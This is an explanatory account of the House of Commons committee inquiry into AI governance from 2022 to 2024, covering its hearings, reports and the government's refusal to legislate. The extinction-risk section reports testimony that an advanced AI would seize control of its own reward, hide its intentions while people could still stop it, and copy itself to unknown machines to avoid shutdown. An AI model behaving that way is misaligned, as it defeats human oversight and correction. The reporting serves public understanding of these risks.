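# The House of Commons inquiry into the governance of AI, 2022 to 2024

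## How the inquiry began and what witnesses told it, October 2022 to July 2023

A cross-party group of MPs, led by the Conservative Greg Clark, held the House of Commons inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence to work out how the United Kingdom should regulate it. According to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the inquiry ran from 20 October 2022 to 28 May 2024 and produced two reports. In the interim report, published on 31 August 2023, the MPs named twelve challenges for AI governance and asked for a bill. They published the final report in May 2024, as that Parliament ended.

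The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee ("the Committee") ran the inquiry. It had six Conservative members, four Labour and one from the Scottish National Party. Until spring 2023 it was called the Science and Technology Committee; it was renamed after the new department it shadowed, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It was a select committee, which examines the work of one government department. A select committee can call witnesses, question ministers in public and publish recommendations, but it cannot make law or oblige the government to do anything. By convention, ministers reply to its reports within two months.

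In October 2022 the MPs set out to examine the effects of AI on society and the economy, whether and how the country should regulate it, and the merits of the government's own proposals. OpenAI released ChatGPT weeks later, which made a fairly specialised inquiry topical.

The government's proposals took firm shape in March 2023, with a white paper called "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), its interim report, gives the white paper's five principles:

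- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

Ministers planned for existing sectoral regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, to apply the principles in their own fields, rather than create a new AI regulator. A central team in government would watch for risks and gaps. The principles would have no legal force at first, but ministers expected to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to them "when parliamentary time allows". Such a duty would require regulators to take the principles into account, but would not by itself give them new powers or put any obligation on the companies that build AI.

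By July 2023 the Committee had heard 24 people in six hearings and received more than 100 written submissions. The witnesses included computer scientists, teachers, people from music and acting, and representatives of Google, Microsoft UK, BT, medical AI firms and the police. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sent a written submission. The Committee relied on OpenAI's technical report and a press interview for the company's reasons for keeping the design of GPT-4 private.

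### Extinction risk

The starkest claim came at the first hearing, on 25 January 2023, when Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told MPs that AI able to outdo people at almost any task "could kill everyone" (Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He drew an analogy with animal training. A dog trained with treats learns to do whatever brings treats, which normally means doing what the trainer wants. If the dog finds the treat cupboard, it no longer needs the trainer, and a bear in the woods would probably just take the bag of treats.

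Cohen said developers train AI for long-term tasks in broadly the same way, by giving it positive feedback for the right actions. While the system is too weak to interfere with the feedback, it can get more only by doing what people like. Once it can gain power and control the feedback directly, the same algorithm leads it to do that instead. A system much cleverer than people would put as much energy as it could into securing its control of the feedback, leaving none for people.

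Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, appeared with him and endorsed everything he had said. Osborne told another dog story, set in Paris in 1908. After being given steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, a dog began pushing children in so that it could rescue them, and was soon doing this every other day. Osborne said that AI also meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want".

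Not all the MPs were persuaded. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people could not just switch such a system off. Cohen replied that a system that clever would avoid raising alarm while people could still stop it, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. For the same reason, he did not think testing a system would help much against catastrophe. Metcalfe thought the scenario unrealistic, and Aaron Bell compared it to the old worry that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen answered that closer study had ended academics' worries about CERN but not their worries about AI.

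Cohen limited his claim to agents that plan over the long term with a learned model of the world. He did not expect the same outcome from systems that only predict or that imitate people, so he wanted to outlaw only certain algorithms. His argument depends most on the assumption that a trained system would pursue the feedback itself rather than the tasks that used to earn it, and no MP pressed him on that assumption.

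Katherine Fletcher put the idea to industry witnesses in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 22 February. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK told her that he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was and that Microsoft was certainly not developing one. Jen Gennai of Google said that humans set the objective of an AI system. That is true but does not answer Cohen, since humans also choose the treats in his example.

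Neither Oxford witness thought the danger was close. Osborne called current AI "very far from human-level intelligence". He said ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with scissors and a sticking plaster, which almost any child could do. That example is now out of date, and he also warned the MPs that the field kept advancing faster than expected. Cohen saw a small chance of superhuman AI within five years and some chance that it would take more than sixty.

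Osborne and Cohen discussed whether any country could hold back while its rivals went ahead. Osborne said that an arms race was already under way, both between the United States and China and among technology firms. Cohen thought the way out was simple in principle. He compared the situation to a race for a button on Mars that is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but in fact kills everyone. If every government understood what the button did, he argued, none would race to reach it. Osborne pointed to nuclear weapons, which also offer a strategic advantage but which states had managed to regulate for several decades.

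The button analogy works because the outcome is certain. A government that saw a one-in-twenty chance of disaster and a nineteen-in-twenty chance of dominance might still go to Mars to press the button. Cohen's argument therefore depends heavily on the "shared understanding" of the risk that he asked for, which the Committee's hearings had not produced.

The Committee recorded a written submission from Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, which described how AI could lead to catastrophe without seizing control. It could help develop new biological or chemical weapons, set off unintended escalation between states, and undermine nuclear deterrence. In its summary, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, the think tank argued that Britain might need more regulation that cuts across sectors and anticipates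 problems. Ministers were calmer, and in the white paper they described existential risks from artificial general intelligence as "high impact but low probability".

### Police facial recognition

The argument about the police concerned facial recognition, which was already in use. Computer Weekly reported that the policing minister, Chris Philp, was pushing for forces to use it nationwide. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 24 May, Lindsey Chiswick, director of intelligence at the Metropolitan Police, explained how the Met's live facial recognition worked. Cameras on a van compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist drawn up for that operation, usually of 8,000 or 9,000 people. If the software finds a match, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The Met had deployed its vans six times in 2023, in Camden,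 in Islington and at the King's coronation, which led to four true alerts, no false alerts and two arrests.

Dawn Butler put a very different figure to Chiswick, that 81% of the people flagged by live facial recognition had been innocent. Chiswick did not recognise it. Six deployments are too few to settle the matter. If half of all alerts were false, four alerts in a row would still all be true one time in sixteen. If the system raised one false alert in every three deployments on average, it would still raise none in six deployments about one time in seven. Chiswick did not say how many faces had been scanned, so nobody could work out an error rate per passer-by. Street figures also cannot show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

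A controlled test is far more informative, and the Met had commissioned one from the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute. Its main finding was about the face-match threshold. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches the threshold. Suppose an innocent passer-by scores 0.59 against somebody else's photograph, and a wanted man in bad light scores 0.62 against his own. With the threshold at 0.56, both trigger an alert. At 0.60 only the wanted man does, and at 0.64 neither does, so the police miss the wanted man. With a lower threshold, the police catch more wanted people but also stop more innocent ones.

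The laboratory found that those extra errors affected ethnic groups unequally. The Register reported that there were no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, and eight between 0.60 and 0.62, with no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At 0.58 and 0.56 the difference was statistically significant, with more black subjects misidentified than white or Asian subjects. Marion Oswald of the Alan Turing Institute told the Committee that 22 of the 33 people falsely identified at 0.56 were black. The laboratory used a watchlist of 178,000 faces, far longer than the Met's, which gave the software many more chances to make a false match, so the absence of any at 0.64 is reassuring. Tony Mansfield, who presented the study, believed that the Met did not use the settings at which the bias appeared.

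Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, was less reassured. It said it had seen documents showing that the Met often ran the system below 0.6 in 2017 and 2018, and as low as 0.55, and that Met policy still treated the threshold as variable. Both accounts can be right, since Mansfield was describing recent practice and the campaigners were describing past practice and what the rules allowed. On this evidence, the software could be fair, depending on the threshold the police chose. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, added that forces had no clear legal duty to test their systems, and that the study covered only one version of one product at particular settings.

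### Copyright and training data

Developers train generative AI on huge quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Since 2014, British law had let researchers copy such works for computer analysis if the research was non-commercial. The government proposed to extend this "text and data mining" exception to any purpose, including commercial AI, but withdrew the plan in February 2023 after protests from the creative industries.

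Two of the protesters gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 10 May (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Jamie Njoku-Goodwin of UK Music, the music industry's trade body, argued on property grounds that anyone who uses another person's work needs permission, and that training an AI on it is a use. He wanted the law to apply when a company feeds works into an AI, because he said enforcement becomes hopeless once the output is online. He also wanted developers to keep records of what they had trained on. None of his members had told him of an AI company asking for a licence.

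Paul Fleming of Equity, the actors' union, was more worried about wages. Dull work such as radio adverts for windscreens helps pay for actors to take badly paid theatre jobs, and advertisers were starting to use synthetic voices built from recordings of real ones. Fleming did not want to stop the technology. Equity had negotiated payment to Peter Cushing's estate when film-makers recreated the dead actor for Star Wars, and he wanted stronger performers' rights in law so that the union could make similar deals with games and AI companies.

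The MPs pressed Njoku-Goodwin on why a machine should need a licence when musicians have always learned from other people's songs. He first answered that human songwriters have souls, which Bell said sounded a little like special pleading. Bell asked whether all 10,000 artists in a training set should get a share of the income from a pop song that resembled none of their work. Njoku-Goodwin said that would depend on the commercial agreement. Bell then suggested that one artist's refusal would achieve nothing, because there might be enough music to train on that was old or whose rights had been signed away. Njoku-Goodwin replied by asking why, in that case, anyone needed an exception to copyright. This was his best answer, although it leaves musicians with a right to refuse and no assurance of being paid.

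The Library and Archives Copyright Alliance took the other side, writing to the Committee that the government was denying the country economic, social and research benefits by dropping the wider exception. Sir Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, had recommended allowing the mining and applying copyright law to what the AI produces. The two camps disagreed about whether infringement happens in training, in which case developers need licences before they start, or only in the output, in which case a musician has to find a song that copies hers and sue.

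### How to regulate

The technology companies liked the government's approach and disliked the European Union's. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, a single law that sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses. Milward told the Science and Technology Committee that the Act would stifle innovation without solving the problems it was meant to solve. He wanted Britain to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the same image-recognition software can find a cancer in a scan or pick a dissident out of a crowd, and restricting the software to prevent the second use would also prevent the first. He offered as a model Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology, whose principles had outlasted the science of their day.

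Katherine Holden of techUK, the industry's trade association, told the Science and Technology Committee in January that the EU's planned fixed list of high-risk applications would need constant updating. But she conceded that the Act would reach any system whose outputs people used in the EU, wherever its provider was based. Many British firms would have to follow the European rules whatever Parliament did, and she asked for some alignment between the two regimes. The Act's reach weakens the case for a distinctively British approach, at least for companies that export.

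Milward's principle also conflicts with Cohen's argument. If the danger lies in how a certain kind of agent works, it exists before anyone uses the agent, and a regulator who looks only at uses will act late. Oswald made a more everyday version of the point to the Committee in May, saying that some technologies, such as software that claims to read emotions from faces, have such a dubious scientific basis that regulators should look at the technology itself.

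Birtwistle saw advantages in leaving AI to regulators who knew their own sectors, but he doubted whether they could do the job. Some fields, such as recruitment, had no regulator of their own, while a House of Lords inquiry had counted 30 bodies with some responsibility for police technology. Even where a regulator existed, it might lack the powers or the money. He suggested a comparison with annual spending on safety elsewhere, which was £140 million at the Civil Aviation Authority, £90 million at the nuclear regulator and £36 million at the rail and road regulator. He thought governing AI would probably cost something of that order, however the government divided up the work. He also thought general-purpose systems like ChatGPT might need a response sooner than the white paper's timetable of more than a year allowed.

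The people closest to the regulators broadly agreed that capacity was a problem. Manish Patel, whose company Jiva.ai builds medical AI, had told MPs in January that the medicines regulator had the expertise but far too few people. Holden supported the government's plan but wanted somebody to map the existing rules and find the gaps.

The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave his view on 4 July 2023 to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions prime ministers. He thought the government could probably do "lots of this without legislation", beginning with access to the companies' models and safety tests on them.

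## The interim report of August 2023 and the government's refusal to legislate

The MPs agreed an interim report asking Sunak for legislation two weeks after he told the Liaison Committee that the first steps in governing AI might not need it. The report was published at the end of August.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had in mind the example of social media, which had been spreading for some twenty years before governments took serious steps against its harms. The Online Safety Bill was still going through Parliament that summer. The MPs preferred the example of fertility treatment, where Parliament had made workable rules after Warnock's inquiry. They admitted that nobody yet knew the best answer to every problem with AI, so they started by listing the problems.

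### The Twelve Challenges

| Challenge | The problem as the MPs defined it |
|---|---|
| 1. Bias | AI can create or prolong biases that society does not accept. |
| 2. Privacy | AI can identify people and use their personal information in ways the public does not want. |
| 3. Misrepresentation | People can use AI to fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character. |
| 4. Access to data | The most powerful AI needs very large datasets, which few organisations hold. |
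| 5. Access to compute | Powerful AI needs a great deal of computing power, which few organisations can get. |
| 6. Black box | Some AI systems cannot explain their results, which makes it hard to meet transparency rules. |
| 7. Open source | Open code may help transparency and innovation. Private code may concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate. |
| 8. Intellectual property and copyright | Some AI makes use of other people's work, so policy must establish their rights and make them enforceable. |
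| 9. Liability | When a third party does harm with AI, policy must settle whether the developer or provider is liable. |
| 10. Employment | AI will disrupt jobs, and policymakers must anticipate and manage this. |
| 11. International coordination | AI is a global technology, so countries must develop the rules for it together. |
| 12. Existential | Some people think AI is a major threat to human life. If it might be, governance must protect national security. |

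Bias, loss of privacy and misrepresentation could already harm people in 2023. For example, criminals could copy a customer's voice to try to get past a bank's telephone voice checks. Access to data and compute is a question of market power. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the MPs that university researchers risked falling behind private developers as the need for computing power grew.

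Copyright and liability were unsettled legal questions. If an employer buys recruitment software that one firm has built on another firm's model, and the software discriminates against women, it is unclear which of the three should be liable. DeepMind suggested dividing responsibility across the supply chain, according to where harm was most likely to arise and what each firm could practically do about it.

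The MPs did not rank the twelve challenges or, at this stage, propose answers. They asked the government to explain how it would address each one. This left the hardest part undone, which was to reconcile the challenges where they conflict. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a law to give researchers access to the big technology firms' data, which would spread market power but also give more people access to personal information. Open code would weaken the largest firms too, but Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued that powerful models would make it easy for people to do a great deal of harm. Requiring transparency can also reduce performance, since the systems that perform best tend to be the hardest to explain. A group of doctors and researchers in Birmingham told the Committee that other parts of medicine are fairly opaque as well, and that a safe and effective tool should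 not have to be explainable.

The MPs treated the existential challenge as a matter of national security. This approach is less well suited to Cohen's scenario than to other dangers witnesses had described, such as new biological weapons or an accidental escalation between nuclear powers, because a system that seizes control of its own feedback is not a foreign enemy and would threaten every country at once. The MPs took no position on how likely these dangers were. They quoted Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce, on "God-like AI" that might destroy humanity, and Joelle Pineau of Meta, who thought such talk crowded out every other discussion.

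The MPs were much more definite in paragraph 16 of the interim report, where they dismissed the idea that AI was magic, or that it could produce sentient machines able to improve themselves and make their own decisions. They said that humans instruct the tool and use what it produces. They had opened the report with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, to show that it was not yet a perfect substitute for human work. This was a fair account of ChatGPT in 2023, but it is out of date on self-improvement. AI agents now do part of their developers' research unaided, as OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The MPs had also tied self-improvement to sentience, but a system does not need to be sentient to help build its successor.

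### The case for a bill

The MPs wanted "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech, which lists the bills the government plans to introduce in the new session of Parliament. They argued that ministers had already foreseen, in the white paper, a due regard duty on regulators. The coming session was the last before a general election. If ministers did not legislate then, a new law was unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By then rules made elsewhere, such as the EU's AI Act, might have become the default and be hard to displace.

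The MPs overstated the government's position on the duty by calling it a "commitment". Ministers had said only that they expected to create the duty after a trial period without it. A bill in November would have cut that trial short, although Parliament could have set a later date for the duty to begin.

The committee's argument about timing was stronger. An election had to take place by January 2025, so the session could last little more than a year, and ministers put the average time to pass a law at about a year. That left barely enough time for a large bill, though a short one could have passed easily if ministers had introduced it early. They would have needed to, because the session ended in May 2024. The committee's forecast that a law would otherwise have to wait until late 2025 was also reasonable. An election in autumn 2024 followed by a year of legislating gives that date, but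 only if the new government puts AI in its first legislative programme.

The argument about the EU was the weakest. As Holden had pointed out, British exporters would have to follow the EU's Act whatever Parliament did. Other countries were also unlikely to copy a clause requiring regulators to bear five principles in mind. The better argument for the bill was its effect on British regulators. Under a legal duty to consider the principles, a regulator that ignored them could have been challenged in court, and regulators with little interest in AI would have had to think about it.

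The MPs' formal recommendation was also milder than their argument. They asked ministers only to confirm whether AI legislation would come "in the next Parliament" and to say what work the government had done on the contents. The MPs may have written "Parliament" when they meant "session".

### Regulators, the summit and a pause

The MPs accepted that relying on existing regulators was a sensible start, because new bodies take time to set up. But they thought the twelve challenges might need stronger central coordination. AI affected the work of many regulators, but only four worked together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

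They also asked for a gap analysis, a review of whether regulators had the money, staff and legal powers to apply the white paper's principles. This was their most important request after the bill, because without checking for gaps in regulators' powers, the government could not know whether it needed a law to fill them.

Sunak had announced a global summit on AI safety for the autumn. The MPs wanted him to invite as many countries as possible, and to set up a separate forum where democracies could protect one another against hostile users of AI. The summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, came close to what they wanted. The EU and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. On the second day Sunak chaired a session for like-minded countries only, while ministers from all 28 countries met separately.

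Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the split to the Committee on 8 November. He said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, nor Western companies customers inside it, so he saw little point in negotiating with China over safety tests on Western models. In the smaller session, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Clifford called the agreement a landmark, but told Dawn Butler that it was not a law and that the parties could in theory withdraw the next day.

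Some people had called for a pause in the development of certain kinds of AI, to let regulation catch up. The MPs rejected this in one sentence because they were not convinced that anyone could bring a pause about. They did not discuss whether a pause would be a good idea if it were possible, although Osborne had cited nuclear weapons to them as an example of states restraining themselves.

The MPs were also wary of the companies. They thought it irresponsible to ignore AI leaders who called for regulation, but noted that leading firms sometimes use rules to keep competitors out. Google could easily afford a licence costing a million pounds, for example, but the fee could put a start-up out of business. The MPs' own bill carried little risk of this because it would have bound regulators, not companies.

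### No bill in the King's Speech

When the interim report came out, Clark said that ministers might need to move "with greater urgency" on the powers they said they would need, according to Digital Health's *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report*. The King's Speech of 7 November contained no AI bill. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), Clark called this disappointing and warned that by 2025 it might be too late for Britain's approach to become the international standard. The Independent reported that he urged ministers to promise a bill in their coming response to the white paper consultation.

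The next day Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, told the Committee that the government was not legislating because it had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. The Information Commissioner's Office had explained how data protection law applied to training and using AI, and had taken at least two significant enforcement actions. Mian said the government would reconsider if regulators reported gaps.

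Tracey Crouch worried that other regulators might act beyond their legal powers. Clark asked for the department's assessment of the Information Commissioner's powers, and Mian offered to cover it in a letter or in the white paper response. Clark also compared Britain with the United States, where draft guidance would require every government agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to report on the algorithms they used, but they had produced only six reports under it in more than a year. Mian denied that Britain was behind.

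Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records a Commons exchange on 9 November about whether to legislate. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State at DSIT, said a law would take about a year, but the next models would arrive within six months. Matt Rodda, for Labour, wanted binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, and observed that ministers had found room in the King's Speech for a bill on London's pedicabs. He asked how the government would make a new company join the voluntary scheme, or stop an existing member from leaving. Donelan answered neither question directly. When Clark asked her to reconsider before the election, she replied that the government would eventually have to legislate but should not rush.

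The government published its formal response to the interim report, HC 248, on 16 November, two and a half months after the report and nine days after the King's Speech had settled the main question of whether to legislate. UK Parliament also lists a letter on AI governance from Clark to Donelan dated 10 November, and her reply of 24 November.

Ministers agreed with the twelve challenges, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*. They linked many of them, including bias, liability and copyright, to foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They listed what they had done so far, including setting up a central team to monitor AI risks and the AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing advanced models that had grown out of Hogarth's taskforce. They wanted to learn more about what AI could do, what risks it carried and how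 a law might work before they wrote one.

Bristows, another law firm, was unimpressed and wrote in its *AI Governance Update* that much of the response repeated earlier announcements. Ministers did, however, promise to say more in their white paper response, which they expected to publish before the end of 2023.

### Donelan's case for waiting

Donelan defended the decision before the Committee on 13 December and confirmed that there would be no AI bill that session. She said that large language models could barely write a coherent sentence four years earlier but could now pass bar exams, and that no country fully understood the risks of what came next. She argued that the institute could test the next models as soon as they were ready, while officials in Brussels had told her that the EU's equivalent office would not be fully working for two or three years. She also feared that early rules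 would stifle innovation, and said some EU members had the same fear about their own Act.

Her case was stronger because most of the leading companies were American, and a British law could have reached them only through their business in Britain. By holding a summit, the government had obtained within months a promise of access to their models, and had persuaded leading companies to publish their safety policies.

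Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, gave the best evidence for waiting. She said some regulators had first thought they needed new powers, but changed their minds as they learned more about AI. British regulators mostly enforce outcomes, such as fairness in the use of personal data, and those duties apply whatever the technology. Regulators typically needed guidance on how to apply them to AI. If Parliament had legislated at the start, it might have granted powers that regulators did not need.

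Stephen Metcalfe, a member of the Committee who also co-chaired the all-party group on AI, agreed with ministers. He said he was pleased that the King's Speech had contained no AI bill, and complained that everyone was calling for legislation but nobody could tell him what it should contain.

These arguments make a strong case against writing a detailed law on advanced AI in 2023, but a much weaker one against the small bill the Committee had asked for, whose contents were clear enough. Clark asked Donelan how a single clause requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles would stifle innovation. She said that regulators had to follow the law anyway, and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on only one aspect of AI. When Clark reminded her that the government had foreseen exactly this duty in its white paper, she replied that it had not promised to introduce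 it within that Parliament or as a standalone measure.

She did not name any harm that the clause would do. Her point about speed is also weak, since the institute could have tested models while Parliament debated a bill, and a slow process is a reason to start early. A better defence would have been that backbenchers and peers might have tried to add amendments on copyright, jobs and much else to a short AI bill, which could have left ministers with the large, hasty law they wanted to avoid.

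The government did worse when questioned about the gap analysis. Graham Stringer asked whether DSIT had begun one, and Donelan spoke of regular contact with regulators. When Clark pressed her, she admitted the department had not done it "as formally" as he had in mind, and said any single analysis might be out of date within months. Munby said officials were working through the regulators systematically but could not yet name definite gaps. Clark suggested publishing the analysis and keeping it up to date, which would have met Donelan's objection. Without a published analysis, it was hard for anyone outside the department to check Mian's assurance in November that no evidence of missing powers had appeared.

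Clark also asked whether the big companies' enthusiasm for safety commitments might be an attempt to block their rivals. Donelan said she was aware of the risk, and that the firms at the summit had ranged in size from five employees to thousands.

### The February 2024 response

Ministers published their response to the white paper consultation in February 2024, later than promised. They still would not "rush to legislate", as Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024) noted, but did not rule out binding requirements for the few organisations developing the most capable general-purpose AI. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper*, they thought voluntary measures were useful for now and expected every country to want targeted mandatory rules eventually.

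Clark had been asking for a law imposing a due regard duty, which would have bound regulators across the whole economy. The new idea was a law that would bind a handful of developers, which came closer to answering Rodda's questions about companies that refused to cooperate.

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which shares its main title with the white paper, also set out ministers' conditions for legislating. They would consider binding rules if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, existing legal powers could not deal with the problem, and they had found a targeted way to reduce the risk. They would also need to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and be confident that a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

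These are sensible questions to ask before passing any law, but ministers attached no dates or measurable thresholds to them and would judge the answers themselves. Much of the evidence would also come from tests that companies allowed voluntarily, so a company that quietly withheld access could make it harder to show that the voluntary system was failing.

The government conceded on the gap analysis and agreed to review regulators' powers. In a statement for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Clark welcomed this and the government's admission that legislation might be needed.

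## The final report of May 2024

Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024, and the Committee met the next day to finish its work on AI before Parliament dissolved. The minutes list five members, all Conservatives, with Stephen Metcalfe in the chair instead of Clark. They agreed all 211 paragraphs without a recorded vote, and Parliament published the report on 28 May. The MPs addressed it to whoever won the election, since nobody knew which government would have to respond.

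### "Stand ready" to legislate

In 2023 the MPs had asked for an AI bill within months. They now said that the next government should "stand ready" to introduce one if the work of regulators, existing laws and the voluntary commitments of leading developers proved insufficient to deal with current and possible future harms.

The final report's request was much weaker than the one the MPs made in 2023, which set a date for a bill and specified its main clause, the due regard duty on regulators. This time they set no date and did not ask for the duty again, although they could have asked for a bill containing it in the next government's first King's Speech.

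Opinion seems to have shifted in the meantime. Metcalfe had said in November 2023 that he was not sure everyone still agreed on the need to legislate. He cited Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had told the visiting MPs that almost all the necessary regulation already existed. By February 2024 Clark was saying, in a statement for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that it was right for ministers to keep legislation "under review".

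The MPs proposed two ways of holding the government to its readiness to legislate. First, it should say more about the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, such as how well models performed or how much computing power developers used to train them. Second, it should lay a review before Parliament every three months, reporting how well the current approach was working, how the technology had changed and whether the criteria had been met.

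Neither measure would have obliged anyone to legislate. For example, ministers might have promised to consider a law once a developer used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. If a developer then did so, the government would have had to admit it in the next quarterly review, and MPs could have asked where the bill was. Ministers could still have answered that existing powers were enough, or raised the threshold. The reviews would have made inaction more embarrassing, but a select committee can hope for little more than that.

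The MPs also left the choice of threshold to the government. The United States already imposed extra duties on developers whose models passed a set level of training compute, and the EU's AI Act was due to do the same from 2025. A compute threshold is easy to apply before release, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Performance tests measure the danger more directly, but the government could run them only on models that companies gave it access to.

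Timing was another weakness. Donelan had said that passing a law took about a year and that new models would arrive within six months, so a government that waited for proof of harm would act late unless it already had a bill drafted. The MPs did not ask for a draft bill, which would have clarified what "ready" meant in practice, though they noted an April 2024 Financial Times report that officials had begun work on one.

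Clark wanted the government to legislate quickly if any regulator turned out to lack the powers it needed. He set out this test in the press release that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issued with the report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. It is easier to check whether a regulator lacks powers than whether a whole approach has proved insufficient.

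### Regulators' powers

Four regulators had given evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 25 October 2023, and none asked for an AI law. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, saw no gap in his own field. Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority was content with its powers. Will Hayter of the Competition and Markets Authority praised the digital markets bill then before Parliament. When Dawn Butler pressed him, he named one omission, that the bill's power to investigate algorithms did not extend to the authority's general competition and consumer work. Clark was surprised by the "sluggishness" of a regulator that had so little to say about improving the bill.

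Dame Melanie Dawes, the chief executive of Ofcom, said its duties covered services regardless of the technology they used. But she conceded it had no general power over deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images of real people. Ofcom could act against broadcasters, and the Online Safety Act, due to become law the next day, would let it make platforms tackle foreign interference in elections. Katherine Fletcher raised a recent fake recording of Keir Starmer, which MPs had tried to contain by warning one another on WhatsApp. Dawes confirmed that nobody in the country could order social media companies to take it down.

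Dawes thought a law on the government's AI principles would not help with this, because Ofcom would still need a specific new responsibility from Parliament. Parliament had recently debated whether to cover disinformation and decided against it to protect free expression. Her argument was a good one against the Committee's own 2023 bill, because under a due regard duty Ofcom would have had to consider fairness and transparency but could not have removed the Starmer recording.

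Two weeks later Clark asked Mian, the DSIT official, whether the Electoral Commission could stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian did not know. Clark said it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if no regulator's powers needed adjusting for AI. Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, replied that, outside the most advanced models, AI mostly changed the scale of old problems. He said medicines have to be safe whether a person or a machine designs them, so the regulator may need more skilled staff but not new powers.

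Clifford's argument works where a regulator already covers the field, but it does not help a job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment program, because recruitment has no regulator of its own. The Ada Lovelace Institute's gap analysis of July 2023 found large parts of the economy unregulated or only partly regulated, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The four regulators could speak only for their own fields, and Edwards himself thought an analysis of the whole economy was important.

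The MPs wanted the next government to publish its gap analysis as soon as possible and to pass any law it showed was needed soon after the election. This was a firmer demand than "stand ready", because anyone could compare a published list of missing powers with the government's bills.

### Coordination and money

AI also raises issues that fall within more than one regulator's remit. Hayter gave the example of Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. These cookies let companies track people across websites, so removing them would improve privacy, but it might also hurt Google's competitors, because the change would not affect Google in the same way. The competition and data protection regulators therefore worked on the case together.

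The four regulators' joint forum had a central staff of about 18. The government planned a steering committee of officials and key regulators. The MPs wanted this committee to guide regulators with overlapping responsibilities and, "where necessary", direct them. They also wanted it to respect the regulators' independence, but did not explain how it could do both.

The MPs were most critical of the funding for regulators. Ministers had announced £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI, and had asked 14 of them to publish their plans. An equal split among the 14 would give each about £714,000. The MPs calculated that this share was 0.0085% of Microsoft's reported UK turnover for the year to June 2023, which implies a turnover of about £8.4 billion.

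The comparison does not show how much regulators need, since Microsoft does not spend its whole turnover on resisting them. The number of specialists the funding would pay for is a more useful measure. If each costs £100,000 a year in salary and overheads, £714,000 would pay for seven for one year. Ofcom already had about 50 people working on data science and machine learning, out of some 1,350 staff. The government had also given the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and its predecessor £100 million over two years, ten times as much as it offered all the regulators together.

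The MPs supported their case by quoting Dawes's warning that the Treasury had held Ofcom's budget flat in cash terms for years, and that any new work on AI would need new money. They left out her next remark, that Ofcom's resources were "broadly adequate" for its existing duties. Her evidence supports more funding for new responsibilities, but does not show that Ofcom was already failing for lack of money.

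The MPs suggested that ministers consider a one-off or regular levy on the AI industry to supplement or replace public funding. The Financial Conduct Authority is already funded entirely by fees from the firms it regulates, and Ofcom also charges the companies it oversees. But the Treasury caps Ofcom's spending, so a levy would help Ofcom only if the Treasury also raised the cap. The MPs did not say which AI companies should pay, or how much.

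### Access to unreleased models

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that governments needed the early access to new models that nine companies had agreed to at Bletchley Park a week before. He said OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but would now lose customers with every month of testing because competitors were close behind. Private companies also lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst cyber and biological threats, he said. Mian added that companies should not be "marking their own homework".

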